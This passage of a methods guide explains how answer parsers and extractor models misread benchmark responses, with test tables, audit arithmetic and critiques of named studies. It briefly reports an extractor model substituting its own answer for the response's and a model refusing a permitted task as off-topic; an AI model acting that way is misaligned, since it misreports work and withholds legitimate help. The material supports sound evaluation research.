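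The report gives EuroLLM 22B an accuracy of 85.5% on GSM8K and its European rival Apertus 70B 80.0%. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, scoring with the regular expression lowered EuroLLM 22B's accuracy on that test by 29.7 points and Apertus 70B's by 0.3. With losses of that size, EuroLLM would trail by about 24 points in the report instead of leading by 5.5. The two studies used different settings, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a developer's choice between a pattern and a judge can decide which model looks better.

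Human-made references have a different limitation. Studies define the intended answer differently, so the same parser output can be right in one study and wrong in another. For example, one model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". Molfese and colleagues' annotators marked such contradictions as having no valid answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* prompted its judge model to disregard the reasoning and consider only the final answer, so the judge would have accepted B whenever B was in the answer key.

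### Which way the errors run

Scoring answers with regular expressions mostly understates accuracy. *BERT-as-a-Judge* found the largest shortfalls on competition mathematics and on questions about a passage, where every model lost points on every test. On multiple choice, the shortfall depended much more on the model. Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B lost almost nothing, while Qwen3 32B lost more than Qwen3 4B, so a more capable model does not always give an answer that a regular expression can extract. Scores were clearly too high only on GPQA, and mostly for weaker models.

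Extractors built from language models are more likely to err in the other direction, because they can supply an answer that the response does not contain. The evidence for this comes from small or specially trained models, and all the figures on how parsing changes accuracy come from open-weight models that newer models outperform. Those figures do not show how often parsers would misread responses from the leading models of late 2026.

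Among tasks parsed with a token-dropping grammar, those with long or exact answers resemble the passages and mathematics in these studies, and those that ask for one action or None are closer to multiple choice. The main difference is that a token-dropping grammar can hide extraction failures from the evaluator. Llama 3 70B's failures on MATH were visible because the regular expression returned nothing for 92% of its responses. A grammar that took the first number it found would have returned an answer for nearly all of them, and the low score would have seemed to reflect poor mathematical ability.

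## Checking a parser before and after an evaluation

Before using a parser on a model's responses, an evaluator can test it on responses written by hand, whose intended answers are known. After the evaluation, the evaluator can check records from the run and read a sample of the responses to find misreadings that the tests did not cover.

### A test set with known answers

Each test pairs a response with the answer the parser should extract from it. It is best to write that answer down before running the parser, because almost any output can look reasonable afterwards. The tests below use the next-action question in which the empty ferry is at l1 and the right answer is `(board c3 l1)`. The last column shows what the grammar Kokel and colleagues printed in their paper would return, based on a hand trace.

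| What it tests | Response | Should extract | Printed grammar returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Not `(sail l1 l0)`, which leaves c3 behind. Do `(board c3 l1)`." | `(board c3 l1)` | `(sail l1 l0)` |
| Retraction | "`(board c2 l1)`. Sorry, I meant `(board c3 l1)`." | `(board c3 l1)` | `(board c2 l1)` |
| Side remark | "Load a car (c3 first): `(board c3 l1)`." | `(board c3 l1)` | `(c3 first)` |
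| Other notation | "board c3 l1" | `(board c3 l1)` | No answer |
| Cut-off text | "The best action is `(board c3`" | No answer | No answer |
| No answer | "I cannot decide (both cars could board)." | No answer | `(both cars could board)` |

The grammar passes only the cut-off test. The response in the last row scores 0 whatever the parser returns, so a test that compared scores would miss the parser's error. The evaluator would then record a wrong answer when the model gave no answer.

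Whether a failure is worth fixing depends on how often models write such responses. Running a few models on ACPBench Hard's development set would show which formats occur and supply real responses for testing the parser. A fix can also break other cases. For example, a rule that skips any action after the word "not" would handle the first row but wrongly skip the action in "Why not `(board c3 l1)`?" The evaluator should therefore rerun every test after each change.

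*SEPAL* (2026), a method for combining the answers of several small models, has such a test suite. It covers letter case, punctuation, cut-off responses and the order in which the parser tries answer markers. It also checks that the parser ignores "yes" and "no" when they only appear in an explanation. During development, the rule for yes-or-no questions missed forms such as "A: Yes". The developers corrected it and re-scored every affected stored response. Generating new responses only where the parser had failed would have given the models a second attempt at those questions. Each results file in *SEPAL* records the parser's version, and the program will not combine answers extracted by different versions.

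Some tests require a decision about what counts as the answer. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) has a written policy for this. The extractor takes the first valid answer if a response lists several, but takes the conclusion if the model reasons step by step or corrects itself. A written policy lets the people who write the tests and the people who later read the sample apply the same standard.

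### Changes that should make no difference

Another kind of test, called metamorphic testing, changes a response in a way that should not affect the extracted answer, then checks that the parser still extracts the same answer. The change might be to put the answer in bold, add a sentence of explanation before it or a comment after it, or reorder the actions in an applicability list. Nobody has to know the right answer, so a program can run the test on thousands of stored responses.

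A single character can change the parsed answer. If a model separates `sail` and `l0` with a tab in `(sail l0 l1)`, the printed grammar returns `(sail l1)`, because its rule for white space covers only spaces and line breaks. Locations in the logistics domain have names such as `l1-0`, and if a model writes that name with a typographic hyphen, the parser drops the hyphen and then the 0, which cannot begin a name, so `(at p3 l1-0)` becomes `(at p3 l1)`. A model that always used such hyphens could be marked wrong on nearly every logistics question that requires one of these names.

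The opposite test is to change the final answer and check that the extracted answer changes too. If replacing c3 with c2 in the model's conclusion doesn't change the extracted answer, the parser is taking it from somewhere else in the response.

The evaluator can also answer all 1,040 questions with text that deserves no points, such as an empty response, a refusal or a copy of the question. Any point this text earns is a false acceptance. For example, the refusal "None of these questions makes sense to me" could score 1 on every reachability question whose answer is None. A related test is to score each response against a different question from the same domain. Some responses will pass by chance, especially on the next-action task, and the share that pass indicates how often a misread answer might be scored as right.

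These tests should go through the whole evaluation program, because a test of the parser alone would not reveal a stop string that cuts off the answer.

### What to record during the run

The raw response is the most important record, because an evaluator can recompute nearly everything else from it. The program should also save what the parser did. Suppose a model answers the applicability question about the full ferry with "Both (debark c2 l0 ) and (sail l0 l1)." Both actions are right, but the space before the first closing bracket makes the printed grammar merge them. A useful record would be:

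| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Why generation ended | End marker |
| Parser version and start symbol | 1.3, `action_list` |
| Extracted answer | `(debark c2 l0 and sail l0 l1)` |
| Position in the response | Characters 6 to 37 |
| Dropped before the answer | "Both" and a space |
| Dropped within the answer | `)`, a space and `(` |
| Dropped after the answer | A full stop |
| Inserted | Nothing |

Dropped tokens are a stronger sign of a parsing error when they come from inside an answer, especially if they are brackets, because tokens dropped before or after an answer are usually just explanation. An evaluator could use these records to list every response in which the parser dropped a bracket inside an answer, and so find this error without reading the other responses. If the parser has fallback rules, the record should also include the rule that supplied the answer.

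The same records divide the responses into three groups. A parse is clean if the parser inserted nothing and dropped nothing between the first and last tokens it kept. It is altered if the parser did either. The remaining responses are unparsed. A clean parse can still be wrong. For example, the remark `(c3 first)` in the test set is one unbroken piece of text that fits the grammar exactly.

### Counts for every model and task

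The shares of clean, altered and unparsed responses can differ greatly between tasks, even for one model. In the study by Sieker and Zarrieß, the parser could read all of OLMo 2 13B's responses in two of the five test settings, but only 87.1%, 38.1% and 5.6% in the others. The average across the five settings is 66%, which is more than 20 percentage points away from the figure for any one of them.

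Publishing these shares beside the accuracies also lets readers check one against the other. Sieker and Zarrieß's table lists none of Qwen3 14B's responses as readable when it judged conclusions in a reasoning task, yet its accuracy there was 54%, an impossible combination. According to their text, the unreadable responses came from the version where the model had to complete the conclusion, and its accuracy there was 0%. The two column headings therefore appear to be swapped.

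In *SEPAL*, the parser read at least 99.76% of responses for every combination of five models and five tests. *SEPAL* concludes that disagreements among its answers came from real differences, not systematic extraction failure. The high parse rate rules out unparsed responses as an important cause of the disagreements, but it doesn't rule out responses that the parser misread.

A study that changes the model or the prompt should report the share of responses parsed in each condition. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make it agree less readily with users. The parser could read more than 88% of responses when the alteration was moderate, but less than 68% at its highest strength. Buchan excluded unparsed responses from the agreement rates, so a rate at the highest strength would have described only about two-thirds of the responses.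 Buchan treated that setting as a breakdown of the model's output and based the main results on lower strengths.

A large gap between the strict and lenient scores for one model or task is a good reason to read those responses first.

### Reading a sample by hand

A misreading that looks clean won't show up in the counts, so someone has to read responses. The reader should see the question and the full response, but not the extracted answer, the score or the answer key. Otherwise the reader may accept a plausible extraction or look harder for mistakes in responses that failed. For ACPBench Hard, the reader could write the response's intended answer in PDDL, or "no answer" if there is none, and run it through the usual validator. Any difference from the original score would come from how the parser read the response.

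*SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure to check a language model that judged responses about cultural norms. Two people labelled 200 responses without seeing the correct labels or the judge's verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements. The sample covered all the error types and model families, but it had only about ten responses from each of the 21 models, too few to estimate a separate error rate for each model.

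The sample must include clean parses because they usually make up most of the responses, so even a low error rate among them can produce many wrong scores. It must also include responses that scored 1, since a reader who checks only the failures can find false rejections but no false acceptances.

Stratified sampling, which takes a separate sample from each group, ensures that the small groups are represented. If 50 of 1,000 responses are unparsed, a simple random sample of 100 would contain only about five of them.

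### An audit of 1,000 responses

Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 responses, of which 700 are clean, 250 are altered and 50 are unparsed. The reader checks 100 clean responses, 100 altered ones and all 50 unparsed ones.

| Group | Responses | Read | False rejections found | False acceptances found | Estimated wrong scores in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 700 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Altered | 250 | 100 | 14 | 4 | 45 |
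| Unparsed | 50 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 25 | 5 | 69 |

The reader found 30 errors in 250 responses, or 12%, but this overstates the overall error rate because the sample contains disproportionately many altered and unparsed responses. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's size corrects for this. The 2 errors in 100 clean parses scale to about 14 in 700, and the 18 in 100 altered parses scale to about 45 in 250. Adding the 10 errors among unparsed responses gives an estimated 69 wrong scores in 1,000, or 6.9%.

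The uncertainty comes from the two groups that the reader only sampled. If a group makes up a share W of all responses, has N members, and the reader finds an error rate p among n of them, the variance of the overall rate is approximately the sum over the groups of

W² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/(n − 1)

The factor 1 − n/N is zero for the unparsed group because the reader checked every response in it. The sum is 0.000139, and its square root, the standard error, is 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 6.9% ± 2.3 points, or 4.6% to 9.2%. This interval is rough because the formula is unreliable when a group has as few errors as the clean parses do here.

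The weighted estimates are 52 false rejections and 17 false acceptances, so the score is too low by 35 responses. If the measured accuracy was 62%, the corrected accuracy is 65.5%, with an interval of about 63.1% to 67.9% that includes only the uncertainty from the audit. The audit also gives the two error rates in the earlier correction formula. About 655 intended answers were right and 345 were wrong or absent, so f is 52/655, or 7.9%, and g is 17/345, or 4.9%.

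The clean parses account for only 14 of the 69 estimated errors but about 60% of the variance, because the group is large. Reading 200 more of them would narrow the margin from 2.3 to 1.7 points if the error rate stayed the same. A simple random sample of 250 responses would have given a margin of about 2.7 points. Stratifying improves the overall estimate only modestly here, but it provides far more altered and unparsed responses to check for what went wrong.

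ACPBench Hard has 120 combinations of model and task (15 models and 8 tasks), with 130 responses each. Reading 100 responses from every combination would mean reading 12,000, so an evaluator would need to compromise. They could sample the three groups across all models, then read more responses from combinations with strange scores, such as GPT OSS 120B on the justification task. The extra responses should not go into the weighted estimate, because the evaluator chose them for looking suspicious. Comparing two models fairly would still require a separate error rate for each.

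### When a sample contains no errors

A sample can contain no errors even when the full set has some. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n randomly chosen responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the error rate could still be as high as about 3% after a sample of 100 with no errors. In the group of 700 clean parses, a 3% error rate would mean about 20 wrong scores. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes a sample of about 300 with no errors.

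Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, asked models in 30 languages whether sentences contained errors. Their parser looks for "yes" or "no" at the start of the response and sends anything else to a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5. This fallback handled fewer than 2% of responses. The researchers reviewed about 50 fallback cases per language, with a native speaker or machine translation to confirm the meaning, and found no mistakes.

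Finding no parsing errors in 50 cases for one language is still consistent with an error rate of about 6%. But the fallback handled only about 2% of responses, so that error rate would affect little more than 0.1% of all responses and is unlikely to have distorted the scores much. The review did not cover the other 98%, which the simple rule had parsed. As described, the rule does not require "no" to be a separate word. If the program works that way, it would parse "Nominative case is wrong here" as "no", meaning that the sentence has no error. Such responses may be rare, since the prompt asked for exactly one word, but checking a small sample of the responses the rule had parsed would have tested that assumption.

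The same gap matters more in Buchan's study, where the parser had three stages:

| How the parser read the response | Responses | Accuracy according to Buchan |
|---|---|---|
| YES or NO as the first word | 1,340 | About 100%, apparently assumed |
| YES or NO early in a sentence, or a phrase such as "I agree" | 587 | 95–96%, from a sample of 100 |
| Unparsed | 73 | Excluded |

The sample came only from the middle row. At the measured error rate, that row contains about 26 errors, and an error rate of 2% in the first row would add 27 more. A response such as "No doubt about it, dogs are better" starts with "no" but agrees with the user. Buchan estimates the parser's overall accuracy at more than 97%. That can be true only if the estimate excludes the 73 unparsed responses, because they alone are 3.65% of the total.

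Buchan's main text says the sample was compared with "human judgement", but the appendix says the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. A parser and a model may misread an ambiguous response in the same way, so a published audit should state who or what read the responses.

*LogicSkills* (2026), a test of formal reasoning, audited its answer-extracting model on 100 responses, balanced across tasks and including both right and wrong ones. An evaluator compared each response with the extracted answer and flagged five cases. People reviewed these and found one clear error, in which the extractor missed a correction made partway through the response. In three others, the response contradicted itself, and in the fifth, the extractor correctly copied a malformed formula without repairing it. *LogicSkills* puts the extractor's accuracy at 98–99%, but one error in 100 is compatible with an error rate of up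 to about 5%. The true rate could be higher still if the evaluator overlooked errors.

### Rereading stored responses and asking again

When a parser fails on many responses, the evaluator can reread the stored text with looser rules or ask the model again. Liang and colleagues tried both. Their looser patterns accepted labels in bold type, labels after a section of reasoning and single words on their own. Most models had no unparsed responses to begin with, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had many:

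| Task | Unparsed at first | Unparsed after rereading |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a norm is universal | 390 | 56 |
| Choosing a norm's country of origin | 598 | 486 |
| Yes-or-no questions about single countries | 87 | 67 |
| Assessing a false statement about a norm | 1,166 | 0 |

Asking again was much less useful. Liang and colleagues repeated the prompts that had produced 74 unparsed responses from three other models, and the parser could not read any of the new responses either. They left out Haiku because it had often refused the task on the grounds that it was meant for software development.

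The last row of the table concerns the format of GPT-5.5's verdicts on Haiku's responses, not the format of the responses themselves. The parser missed the one-word verdict "Evasive" because it expected a longer text. This does not explain why only Haiku's verdicts went missing, since the judge's prompt asked for exactly one word for every model. The published evasion rate of 19.78% also corresponds to about 1,122 verdicts, 44 fewer than the 1,166 that the parser reportedly recovered as "Evasive". The stored verdicts could resolve both discrepancies.

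Liang and colleagues kept the remaining unparsed responses in the total but did not count them as errors. Because they calculated accuracy on the first task as 1 minus the error rate, each unparsed response counted as correct. Haiku's reported accuracy is 88.7%, but it would be 87.0% if the 56 unparsed responses counted as wrong. Without the rereading, 390 unreadable responses would have counted as correct.

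On the country-of-origin task, Haiku has the lowest rate of choosing a wrong country, at 12.0%, but 14.6% of its responses were unparsed. If the unparsed responses were spread evenly over the questions, Haiku's rate among parsed responses would be about 14%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would have the lowest rate, at 12.9%. Liang and colleagues do exclude Haiku when they compare how often models gave harmful responses, because its refusals make it look safer than it is.

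### A second model as reader

A language model can read far more responses than a person can, but it may solve the question itself instead of reporting the answer in the response. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) found that smaller models often did this, and used fixed rules to limit false acceptances. The extractor xFinder also solved questions itself in the tests described earlier.

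A second model may also repair an answer, for example by finishing an action that was cut off or replacing a car that does not exist, and its instructions can encourage this. *Promptception* (2025), a study of how prompts affect image-and-text models, asks GPT-4o mini to infer the "most likely intended answer" when a search pattern finds no letter. This is reasonable for a vague response, but it lets the extractor choose an answer that the first model never chose.

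The policy in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* forbids the extractor to judge truth, infer missing information or repair an answer. However, the extractor receives the original question, so it could still do these things. Burkert and colleagues give their fallback model only the text of the answer, not the sentence being tested, so it cannot judge the grammar itself.

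MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes a more elaborate safeguard for a benchmark in which models measure features of medical images. The published scores come from a pattern that accepts an answer only inside special tags. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, also reads every response, without seeing the image or the right answer, and has to quote the sentence that contains the answer. A program checks that the quotation appears in the response and takes the numbers from the quotation, so the second model cannot introduce a number that the first one never wrote. The second model could still quote the wrong sentence, such as one with a measurement that the first model later corrected.

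The table shows the share of responses in which each method found an answer:

| Task | Responses | Strict pattern | With the second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and lesion size | 43,938 | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 93.4% | 98.4% |

MedVision calls these figures success rates, but the strict ones are exactly 100% minus the share of responses that the pattern rejected. The figures therefore seem to measure how often the parser found an answer, not how often the measurement was right. For Llama 3.2 11B, the figure for tumours and lesions rose from 14.5% to 97.9%, so the model nearly always gave an answer, whether or not its measurements were accurate.

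The second reading never overrides an answer that the strict pattern found, so any mistakes by the pattern remain in both sets of results. MedVision reports how often the two methods agree on responses that both can read. This is a useful check, although agreement is likely to be higher on those tidy responses than on the untidy ones that only the second model can read. The responses on which they disagree are worth reading by hand.

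MedVision also separates responses that give no answer from the roughly 0.4% of responses that neither method could process. The full second reading takes about 13 hours on two H100 processors. Its output is not exactly the same each time, even with random sampling switched off, so MedVision advises evaluators to keep and publish the second model's output.

Before relying on a second model to extract answers, an evaluator can test it on responses that end with a wrong answer or without one. A good extractor returns the wrong answer unchanged and reports when there is none. Easy questions make the best test because the second model is most likely to answer them correctly itself and substitute that answer for the one in the response.

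### What a published evaluation should state

- The parser's rules and version, with the full prompt for any model that extracts answers
- The stop strings, the length limit and the share of responses that reached it
- The shares of clean, altered and unparsed responses for each model, task and condition
- How unparsed responses count towards the score, and what the score would be if they counted differently
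- Strict and lenient scores for the same responses
- How the audit sample was drawn, who or what read it and what the readers could see
- The number of responses read in each group, with false rejections and false acceptances listed separately
- Where to find the raw responses and the parser's records
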